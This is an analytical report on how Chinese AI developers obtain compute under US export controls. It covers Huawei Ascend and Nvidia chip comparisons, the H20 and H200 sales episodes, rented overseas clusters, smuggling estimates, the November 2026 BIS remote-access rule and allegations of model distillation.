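Epoch AI's data allow a rough test. In August 2025 DeepSeek released V3.1 and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model.

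| | Training operations | Capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 138.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |

DeepSeek used about a quarter less compute than OpenAI and scored about a point lower, which is well within the margin of error. OpenAI had far more chips but could still build an efficient model when it wanted one. OpenAI may have used its larger models to help build it, and the compute figure doesn't include training those models.

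Chinese models are not always cheaper to use. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, on seven tests. V4 cost less on five, and across all seven its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

The controls may not have helped DeepSeek, even if scarcity did produce its methods. A method that doubles the work each chip can do gives a developer with 50 chips the equivalent of 100. A rival with 500 chips that adopts the same method gets the equivalent of 1,000, so the gap between them grows from 450 to 900. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so its rivals can adopt them.

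The developers' behaviour supports this reply. Lau said that Tencent's computing efficiency was multiplying every year, but he still expected the shortage to delay its next model. DeepSeek, which is known for its efficiency, raised more than 150 billion yuan in 2026, partly to buy servers.

The chip shortage may still change what researchers work on. It gives them more reason to look for more efficient methods, but lets them run fewer experiments to find them. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence thought the leaner Chinese approach might sacrifice some performance and left open which approach would do better. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, thought DeepSeek's efficient design might help it cope with the latest restrictions better than Z.ai or Moonshot.

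Z.ai is trying both approaches. On 23 November, with GLM-5.5 behind schedule, it released GLM-5.4, a redesign of an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company said the new design performed as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. It is still trying to finish a larger model, so it does not seem to regard the redesign as a replacement for one.

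## Do developers use Chinese chips because it pays or because they are told to?

Chinese developers often run their models on Chinese chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend line, but rarely train their largest models on them. Developers have a commercial reason to use Ascend chips, which are often better value than Nvidia chips at current prices in China. But Nvidia chips are expensive there partly because government policy keeps them scarce. Washington restricts sales, and since the summer of 2025 Beijing has also discouraged or limited purchases.

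### How the chips compare

An AI chip's usefulness depends mostly on how fast it calculates and how fast it fetches data from memory (its memory bandwidth). Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR uses cheaper, slower memory. The 950DT, due in the fourth quarter, uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips.

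The table combines Epoch AI's figures for the Huawei chips with Nvidia's published specifications. Calculation speed is in trillions of operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

| | Calculation | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 1,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 1,000 | up to 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
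| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | about 4,500 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |

The 950DT is clearly better than the H20, which Nvidia weakened to meet the 2023 rules. The 950DT computes half as fast as the H200 but has most of its bandwidth. The B300 is far ahead of both the 950DT and the H200, but the US does not allow its sale to China.

Huawei's software is a bigger handicap than these figures suggest. Nvidia's CUDA, the software that programmers use to control its chips, is much more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. An analyst at the research firm Omdia, quoted by The Standard in January 2026, said developers needed two to four times as much computing power to train a model on Chinese chips. That estimate predates the 950, which Huawei designed to work more like Nvidia's chips so that programmers could switch more easily.

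Huawei made about half of the Chinese AI chips sold in China in 2025. Its competitors include Cambricon, which according to Chan planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, and Alibaba and Baidu, which design their own chips.

### Why inference comes first

A model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of calculation, then generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, so generation speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

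If a model needs 40 GB of parameters for each token, a 950PR could fetch them 40 times a second (1,600 GB/s ÷ 40 GB), a 950DT 100 times and an H200 120 times. With one user, each chip could generate at most that many tokens per second. Serving many users together raises the total because they share each fetch, but the 950PR is still at a disadvantage. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for processing prompts and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

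Training requires more reliable chips and more software work than inference. Thousands of chips work on one calculation for weeks and exchange results at every step, so one slow or faulty chip can hold up all the others. Researchers also keep changing the model's design, and each change may need new software. For inference, engineers can adapt a finished model to a chip once and use the result for months. If a group of chips fails, another group can take over its requests.

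### How Huawei links weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. The company said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 systems built from its older 910C chip, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each system contained 384 chips, the total would be at least 384,000.

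The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, also due in the fourth quarter, is much larger. It puts 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group of 1,024 chips, and connects eight groups:

64 × 16 × 8 = 8,192 chips

Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei can't do this for 8,192 chips, so data travelling between distant racks has to share connections and may be slowed by congestion. Performance therefore depends on software that keeps most exchanges between nearby chips.

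This design suits models that use only a few of their parts for each token, as most leading Chinese models do. With more chips, each one has to hold fewer parts, and the messages between them are small. But a SuperPoD fills 160 cabinets. On 4-bit numbers, the format that favours Nvidia most, it can do about 17 times as many calculations per second as one rack of 72 B300s, or about a tenth as many per cabinet. Chan also notes that Huawei's systems use power less efficiently than American ones.

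### What a chip costs in China

AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) reports that DeepSeek was ordering 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, at an estimated total of US$2.56 billion, or US$16,000 each. Epoch AI assumes a price of about US$20,000 each.

Nvidia's chips cost much more. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s sold for over 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The table divides each chip's speed by its price. For the B300, it uses Epoch AI's estimate of the ordinary price and the price of the servers DeepSeek hoped to buy.

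| | Price per chip | Billion operations a second per dollar | Bandwidth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | US$16,000–20,000 | 50–63 | 200–250 MB/s |
| H200 in China, late 2025 | about US$37,000 | 53 | 129 MB/s |
| H200 in China, October 2026 | about US$112,000 | 18 | 43 MB/s |
| B300, ordinary price | about US$40,000 | 113 | 200 MB/s |
| B300 in China, autumn 2026 | about US$354,000 | 13 | 23 MB/s |

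The Chinese prices for Nvidia chips include the rest of the server, so the comparison slightly favors the 950DT. Even so, the 950DT offers around five times as much bandwidth per dollar as an H200 at the October price, which makes it attractive for generating answers. It also offers about three times as much computing power per dollar, but that advantage roughly disappears if training on it takes two to four times as much computation.

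At the late 2025 price, Nvidia's H200 would match Huawei's 950DT on cost per unit of computing power and be much cheaper for training once software is taken into account. Officials who want developers to buy from Huawei therefore have a reason to keep H200s scarce.

### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia sold US$4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025. On 9 April the US government told the company it needed a licence to sell them to China, which left it unable to ship another US$2.5 billion that quarter. Customers had therefore wanted about US$7.1 billion of the chips, and Beijing had not publicly objected to the purchases.

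In July Nvidia announced that Washington had promised to grant the licences. Reuters reported that the company then ordered 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, because Chinese demand was strong. Nvidia already had 600,000 to 700,000 in stock.

On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses in the H20. Nvidia denied that the weaknesses existed. Bloomberg reported in August that officials had urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product for China.

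Nvidia sold only about US$50 million of H20s in the quarter to October, around 1 per cent of its sales before the ban. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said large orders had not materialised because of geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Washington was also partly responsible, since it issued the first licences only in August and wanted 15 per cent of the revenue. But better Chinese chips can't explain a 99 per cent fall in six months, especially when Nvidia had just ordered more stock to meet demand.

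### The H200 in 2026

The H200 is a better test because it is much more useful for training. After meeting China's president at a summit in 2025, Donald Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and BIS began considering applications case by case in January 2026. By May, the US government had approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. But deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

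That month The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of the chips for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference.

ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August. The US government had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but the Chinese government wanted them to keep the chips outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers could grow, according to a Financial Times report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators said the companies could send the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system.

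Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there by early November. Several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Even if all ten approved companies had received that many, their total would have equaled a sixth of the stockpile.

On 17 November Kress, now Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold US$2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). BIS had published its rule on remote access the day before, and Nvidia's chair spoke of national security changing the company's market, but neither shows who or what caused the halt.

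Nvidia's sales seem too low to account for the stockpile in Hong Kong. At the late 2025 price, US$2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 H200s, little more than a tenth of the number there. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or Reuters' sources overestimated its size.

The table separates what companies wanted from what each government allowed.

| | What companies wanted | Washington | Beijing | What companies got |
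|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, early 2025 | About US$7.1 billion worth in one quarter | Allowed until April | No known objection | US$4.6 billion worth |
| H20, August to October 2025 | Enough for Nvidia to order 300,000 more | Allowed with a licence | Discouraged | About US$50 million worth |
| H200, 2026 | More than officials let in; total unknown | Up to 100,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent | Reportedly fewer than 200,000 in all, for training | About 10,000 each for several companies |
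| RTX Pro 5500, autumn 2026 | More than 3 million | Allowed under the export rules | Unclear | Unknown |

Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, with a combined list price above US$35 billion. That is almost three times the US$12 billion in revenue that Huawei expected from all its AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

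This is strong evidence that the internet companies don't buy Chinese chips out of loyalty. The 950PR closely resembles a related Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 6000, so these companies seem to want Nvidia even for work that Huawei's chip does fairly well. However, Huawei planned to ship only 750,000 950PRs in 2026, so a company that preferred Huawei might have ordered from Nvidia because Huawei could not supply enough. Chinese officials could also block these cards, as they reportedly blocked the RTX Pro 6000D.

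### What have developers trained on Chinese chips?

At the July conference in Shanghai, Chinese chipmakers displayed clusters labelled as tested or "ready" for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba or MiniMax. The labels mean that the models run on the chips, not that their developers trained them there. There is much less public evidence about training on Chinese chips.

| Model | What happened | How much it shows |
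|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips | A large model (718 billion parameters), but trained by the chips' own designer |
| DeepSeek's R2, 2025 | DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend and returned to Nvidia | Failed even with Huawei's engineers helping |
| Z.ai's GLM-Image, early 2026 | Z.ai trained it entirely on Chinese chips | Full training, but of a small model (16 billion parameters) |
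| Z.ai's GLM-5.2, 2026 | Z.ai trained a version of it on Ascend | A large model, but it is unclear how much of the training this covered |

DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips is the best-documented case of official pressure on a developer's training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend after R1's success. When training failed, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. Officials have since accepted much the same division by allowing some imports of Nvidia's H200 for training while steering inference to Chinese chips.

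Z.ai's work with Ascend chips is weaker evidence of its preferences, because Z.ai is on the Entity List and can't count on buying American chips even when its competitors can. Any developer in that position would want an alternative, whatever it thought of national self-reliance.

Wu and colleagues concluded from job advertisements that developers use Chinese chips fairly often for inference but rarely for pre-training, the long first stage in which a large model learns from huge amounts of text. They thought developers sometimes used the chips to train small models or to refine large ones after pre-training. ByteDance advertised for one engineer to speed up inference on Nvidia chips and another to work with processors such as Ascend and Cambricon.

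Paul Triolo, writing for Asia Society, expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move work to Huawei's Ascend chips gradually, starting with inference and refinement. He thinks they will move pre-training only if the Ascend 950 proves reliable or Nvidia chips become too hard to get. He thinks the SuperPoD's first users will probably be Huawei, state-backed cloud providers, telecoms companies and others that need an entirely Chinese system.

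DeepSeek's reported order in Inner Mongolia may show that it is moving to Chinese chips faster. AsiaAI.FYI took the order as a sign that Chinese companies will accept weaker chips in return for a secure supply at home. A simpler explanation is that the Chinese chips offer more computing power for the money. At October prices, US$2.56 billion would buy about 23,000 H200s, which on paper could do less than a third as many calculations per second as 160,000 950DTs. DeepSeek may also plan to use the new chips for inference, so the order doesn't show that it has solved the problems that stopped R2.

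### Can Huawei make enough?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million much faster chips, so Huawei's total computing power will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4 per cent for 2026, even though it assumes that Huawei will make 2 million chips.

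DeepSeek's order would take half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Huawei can't quickly make more because an Ascend chip takes about eight months to manufacture, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited in The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*.

Experts disagree about what most limits chip production. Chan points to processor factories such as SMIC's, which lose many chips to defects. Epoch AI points to HBM. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* supports Epoch AI's view, estimating that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it made nothing else. Huawei's decision to sell half its chips with slower memory also makes more sense if HBM is scarcer than processors.

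Many of these chips contain foreign parts, so a developer that buys from Huawei still depends on foreign suppliers. Huawei evaded US controls in 2024 by buying about US$500 million worth of processor wafers from TSMC through another company, and Chinese companies stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before new restrictions took effect. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use the slower memory, which Chinese factories can probably supply, and the remaining 510,000 or so will depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

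Despite the shortage, Huawei began selling foreign customers access to Ascend 950 clusters on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei evidently values a position in foreign markets enough to commit some chips that Chinese developers could have used.

### Did the controls create Huawei's market?

Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market before the controls. Chan cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that Chinese chipmakers had 41 per cent in 2025. Park's *The Great Decoupling* reports that the broker Bernstein expects Huawei to have about half the market in 2026 and Nvidia about 8 per cent. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, has said that Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

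Such forecasts depend heavily on what officials allow. Nvidia's licensed sales reached US$2.4 billion in one quarter, close to the quarterly average of US$3 billion that Huawei expected. If the big order for graphics cards went through, Nvidia could easily overtake Huawei again.

Some evidence suggests that China wanted self-reliance in chips regardless of US export controls. Well before the controls, SMIC was founded in 2000, and in 2014 the government planned to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030. In 2025 and 2026, Washington twice reopened the Chinese market to an Nvidia chip, and Beijing twice held back purchases. If US controls had been Huawei's only protection, Nvidia should have won back many more customers.

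But Beijing had that ambition for years while letting Nvidia take nearly the whole market. Chan argues that US actions made a long-standing goal urgent. The first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips and kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and the Biden administration followed with the controls of 2022 and 2023. Chinese officials then had good reason to fear that Washington could cut off any chip their companies came to rely on, and the three-month H20 ban must have strengthened that fear.

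The best explanation is probably that Beijing would have supported Chinese chipmakers anyway, but US controls made it willing to do so even when this hurt its own AI developers. This would also explain why lifting a restriction did not undo its effects. Even if a company can return to its old supplier when a ban ends, officials who expect another ban will want it to keep buying Chinese chips.

US limits on chip sales send customers to Huawei, but it can't serve them all because the controls also restrict its access to memory and chipmaking machines. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues for keeping the controls because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. It says that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's output. Chan expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term but perhaps speed up Chinese chipmaking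 later.

These views are compatible because they concern different periods. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output of computing power could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. By 2030, however, Chinese factories could be making many times as much HBM as they do now.

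## How do developers reach foreign chips and models, and what happens when the US closes the route?

Developers have looked for other ways to use American technology because Huawei can't supply them all and buying Nvidia's chips legally takes permission from two governments. They have rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which was largely lawful until November 2026. Smugglers have also brought chips into China in breach of US export controls, and some of these have probably reached developers. American companies accuse several developers of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation breaks the companies' terms of service, but it is less clear whether it breaks any law.

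### Renting chips abroad

In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But in May 2025 BIS warned that a data centre might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

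The rules for owning chips abroad were stricter. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. BIS left some doubt about whether this requirement still applied when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, and clarified that it did only on 31 May 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that nobody knew how many chips had gone to such subsidiaries in the meantime, and that data centres could keep using them.

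TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance moved more of their training to Singapore and Malaysia after Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. The newspaper said DeepSeek was an exception because it had bought many Nvidia chips before the bans and trained its models in China.

ByteDance has the largest known deal. The Daily Perspective's *ByteDance's $2.5 Billion Malaysia Play Exposes the Limits of AI Export Controls* (2026) reported that the company was using Aolani Cloud, a Malaysian provider, and that Nvidia and US regulators considered the arrangement legal. The table also includes ByteDance's talks in Indonesia, from The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, and two cases described by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The B200 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow exporters to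 sell to China.

| Customer | Where | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s, worth US$2.5 billion |
| Tencent | Through a Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s, in a US$1.2 billion deal |
| ByteDance | Indonesia | More than 7,000 B200s (in talks) |
| INF Tech, a Shanghai startup | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells |

These deals cover about 60,000 chips, with roughly the computing power of 140,000 H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023. The real total is probably much higher. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish what they rent to Chinese customers. The upper end would be nearly half of all advanced AI compute sold worldwide since 2022, so it is better read as a ceiling than a likely amount.

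ByteDance's purchase looks sensible. The B200 chips in Malaysia cost about US$69,000 each, including the rest of the system. That is three or four times the price of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but a B200 is about four and a half times as fast at calculation. Per dollar, the B200 offers slightly more computing power but about half as much memory bandwidth. Training on Chinese chips also takes extra work, which makes the B200 clearly the better buy for training. ByteDance evidently put performance ahead of self-reliance, but it didn't have to overpay, so the deal is weak evidence that it is pursuing AGI at any price.

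Even without US export controls, ByteDance would have a reason to rent in Malaysia, because it needs chips to serve its more than a dozen AI apps, several of which have large audiences abroad. Still, Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Chinese executives have said US chip limits hold back China's AI development.

Renting chips abroad does not necessarily put a company at odds with Beijing. A cluster in Malaysia gives a developer fast chips without taking a customer from Huawei inside China, as do the H200s that officials wanted ByteDance and Tencent to keep outside the mainland.

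### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell lawful rental from smuggling, because the chip purchase looks the same in both cases. For years, BIS allowed such a company to buy Nvidia chips, keep them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese developer. Sending the same chips to China without a licence would be smuggling.

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get round the controls. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no evidence of diversion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after acknowledging a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on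 sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that she had helped arrange US$12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

BIS published its remote access rule four days after the resignation. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal, but officials had been working on it before then. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* said the rule could help the department answer its critics. The Information also reported that Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang had enabled more than US$7 billion in chip sales to China.

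US$7 billion would buy about 100,000 B200s at the price of ByteDance's Malaysian chips. If the figure is right and the chips ended up in China, this one channel would rival everything investigators had documented by the end of 2025.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and investigative reports of missing or diverted chips up to the end of 2025. This was about a quarter of the compute that China had bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal supply of around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then allowed for undetected smuggling.

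| Epoch AI's estimate | Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of China's total compute |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | about 19% |
| Median | 660,000 | about 35% |
| High | 1.6 million | about 57% |

The shares in the low and high rows assume that the lawful supply stays at 1.2 million. Epoch AI has 90 per cent confidence in the range, so smugglers may have supplied anywhere from a fifth to more than half of China's compute.

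Other estimates are also large. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, most likely about 140,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm of that name, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would power roughly 1.1 million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including server and cooling. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the total in H100 equivalents would be higher if the shipments included them. The 1.5-gigawatt figure dates from December 2026, so it may include nearly a year of smuggling that Epoch AI's estimate doesn't.

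Prosecutions give firmer evidence, but of smaller amounts. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four people in Florida over exports that included 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. In December it announced a Texas case involving at least US$160 million worth of H100s and H200s that the defendants had exported or tried to export. A company and its owner pleaded guilty in that case. In the biggest case, in March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about US$2.5 billion worth of servers as part of the scheme, and at least US$510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

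Prosecutors mostly charge sellers and middlemen, so these cases provide little evidence about which developers used the chips. Most of the specific allegations concern DeepSeek. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips, and Nvidia replied that it had seen nothing to substantiate this. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells in Inner Mongolia. Neither the government nor the press has published proof.

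DeepSeek sought more money partly because the price of B300 servers was rising, which makes the allegation more believable. Exporters can't legally send B300s to China, so a developer pricing these servers is at least considering smuggled ones, which cost nearly nine times the ordinary price.

A developer that pays this much badly wants the fastest chips, as the AGI motive predicts. The purchase could also have a commercial explanation, since DeepSeek's investors are paying for better future models and would probably mind a late model more than an expensive server. Buying smuggled chips is much harder to reconcile with serving the state, because officials want developers to buy from Huawei.

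### What the November rule says

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to such a data centre. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't avoid the licence requirement simply by not asking where its chips will go.

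A Chinese developer therefore gains nothing by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. A holding company registered in the Cayman Islands presumably doesn't help either if the developer runs its business from Beijing. The location of the data centre doesn't matter for this part of the rule, so a cluster in Japan is treated the same as one in Malaysia.

The licence requirement starts at 12 million points on the scale that BIS uses to score chips, according to Morrison Foerster. The score of a group of chips is the sum of their individual scores. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million points with roughly 50,000 high-end chips:

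790,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 15,800 points per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is about the score of an H100. A B200 scores about 36,000, so the limit is about 330 B200s. ByteDance's Malaysian cluster is more than 100 times the limit, and INF Tech's is about seven times the limit.

A developer could still do useful work below the limit. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 used 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, for just under two months. With 760, it would have taken about five months. The rule adds together data centres that work as a single system, so a developer can't avoid the limit by splitting one training run between linked sites.

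The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre begins serving Chinese companies above the limit, its owner or operator, or whoever transfers the chips, must get a licence. BIS makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos. ByteDance could rent a large cluster to choose videos for its users but not to train its Seed language models. This exception may be difficult to police, because the same chips can be used for both.

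The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft, for example, can bring chips to its Malaysian data centre without this particular licence, but a Malaysian competitor can't. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

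Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. The rule also gives Chinese chip designers fewer ways to get advanced chips made abroad.

News reports disagreed about the rule's timing and reach. The rule took effect on publication, not in 90 days as Inquisitr wrote; the 90 days apply to data centres that were already serving Chinese companies. It covers data centres anywhere that serve companies from embargoed countries, whereas Johnson described restrictions on data centres located in those countries.

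| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS makes the text public |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Deadline for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit must have a licence to continue |

BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so this is not a complete ban. But it says it wants to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, so an application to rent thousands of Blackwells for that purpose is unlikely to succeed.

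The legality of older deals is also uncertain. Morrison Foerster finds that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about whether past rentals to Chinese companies were lawful, so a data centre operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may worry about its past rentals as well as its future business. Congress had been working on a clearer legal basis. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring such access under export law. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explained the bill to exporters in March.

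### What happened to the rented chips

The rule quickly affected data centres. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted US$12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That is about five times the value of the chips in ByteDance's Malaysian cluster. Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold.

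For developers, the rule is more likely to disrupt training, and Tencent, Alibaba and people close to the startups soon spoke of delays or slower growth. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train their models at home and run them abroad. Inference can run on groups of chips small enough to stay below the rule's threshold. Training in China would require more powerful chips there, where developers can choose between Huawei's chips, a limited number of licensed H200s, and smuggled Blackwells. By closing the lawful route, the United States has given developers a stronger reason to use smuggled chips, although the new checks on Southeast Asian buyers should also make smuggling harder.

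### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer only has to send it a large number of questions and collect the answers. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and neither offers its services in China.

Export controls do not cover these answers. BIS's AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the November rule abolished that control, according to Morrison Foerster. The control would not have stopped distillation, because a developer can distil a model without having its weights.

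OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and repeated the accusation in a memo to a House committee in February 2026. Anthropic published more detailed claims that month, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

For comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 training examples in its R1 paper to distil R1 into smaller models.

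| | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Compared with DeepSeek's 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | about a fifth |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | about 4 times |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | about 16 times |

The three companies did not immediately respond to Anthropic's claims. In September 2025, DeepSeek had answered OpenAI's earlier accusation in material published with its R1 paper in Nature. It denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but said the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by those models, so R1 might have learned from them indirectly.

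### How much can distillation explain?

In the R1 experiment, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen trained on R1's examples solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics competition. The same model reached only 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. Learning from a stronger model can therefore save a developer a great deal of research, and it may not take many examples. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) reports roughly doubling a similar model's score on the same competition with 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers from Google's Gemini. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could therefore have mattered despite being few.

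But both experiments started with a capable model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that weaker models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style without much of its knowledge. A developer still has to build a strong base model, which for V3 meant processing 14.8 trillion tokens. If each of DeepSeek's alleged exchanges with Claude contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million, or 0.002 per cent of that amount.

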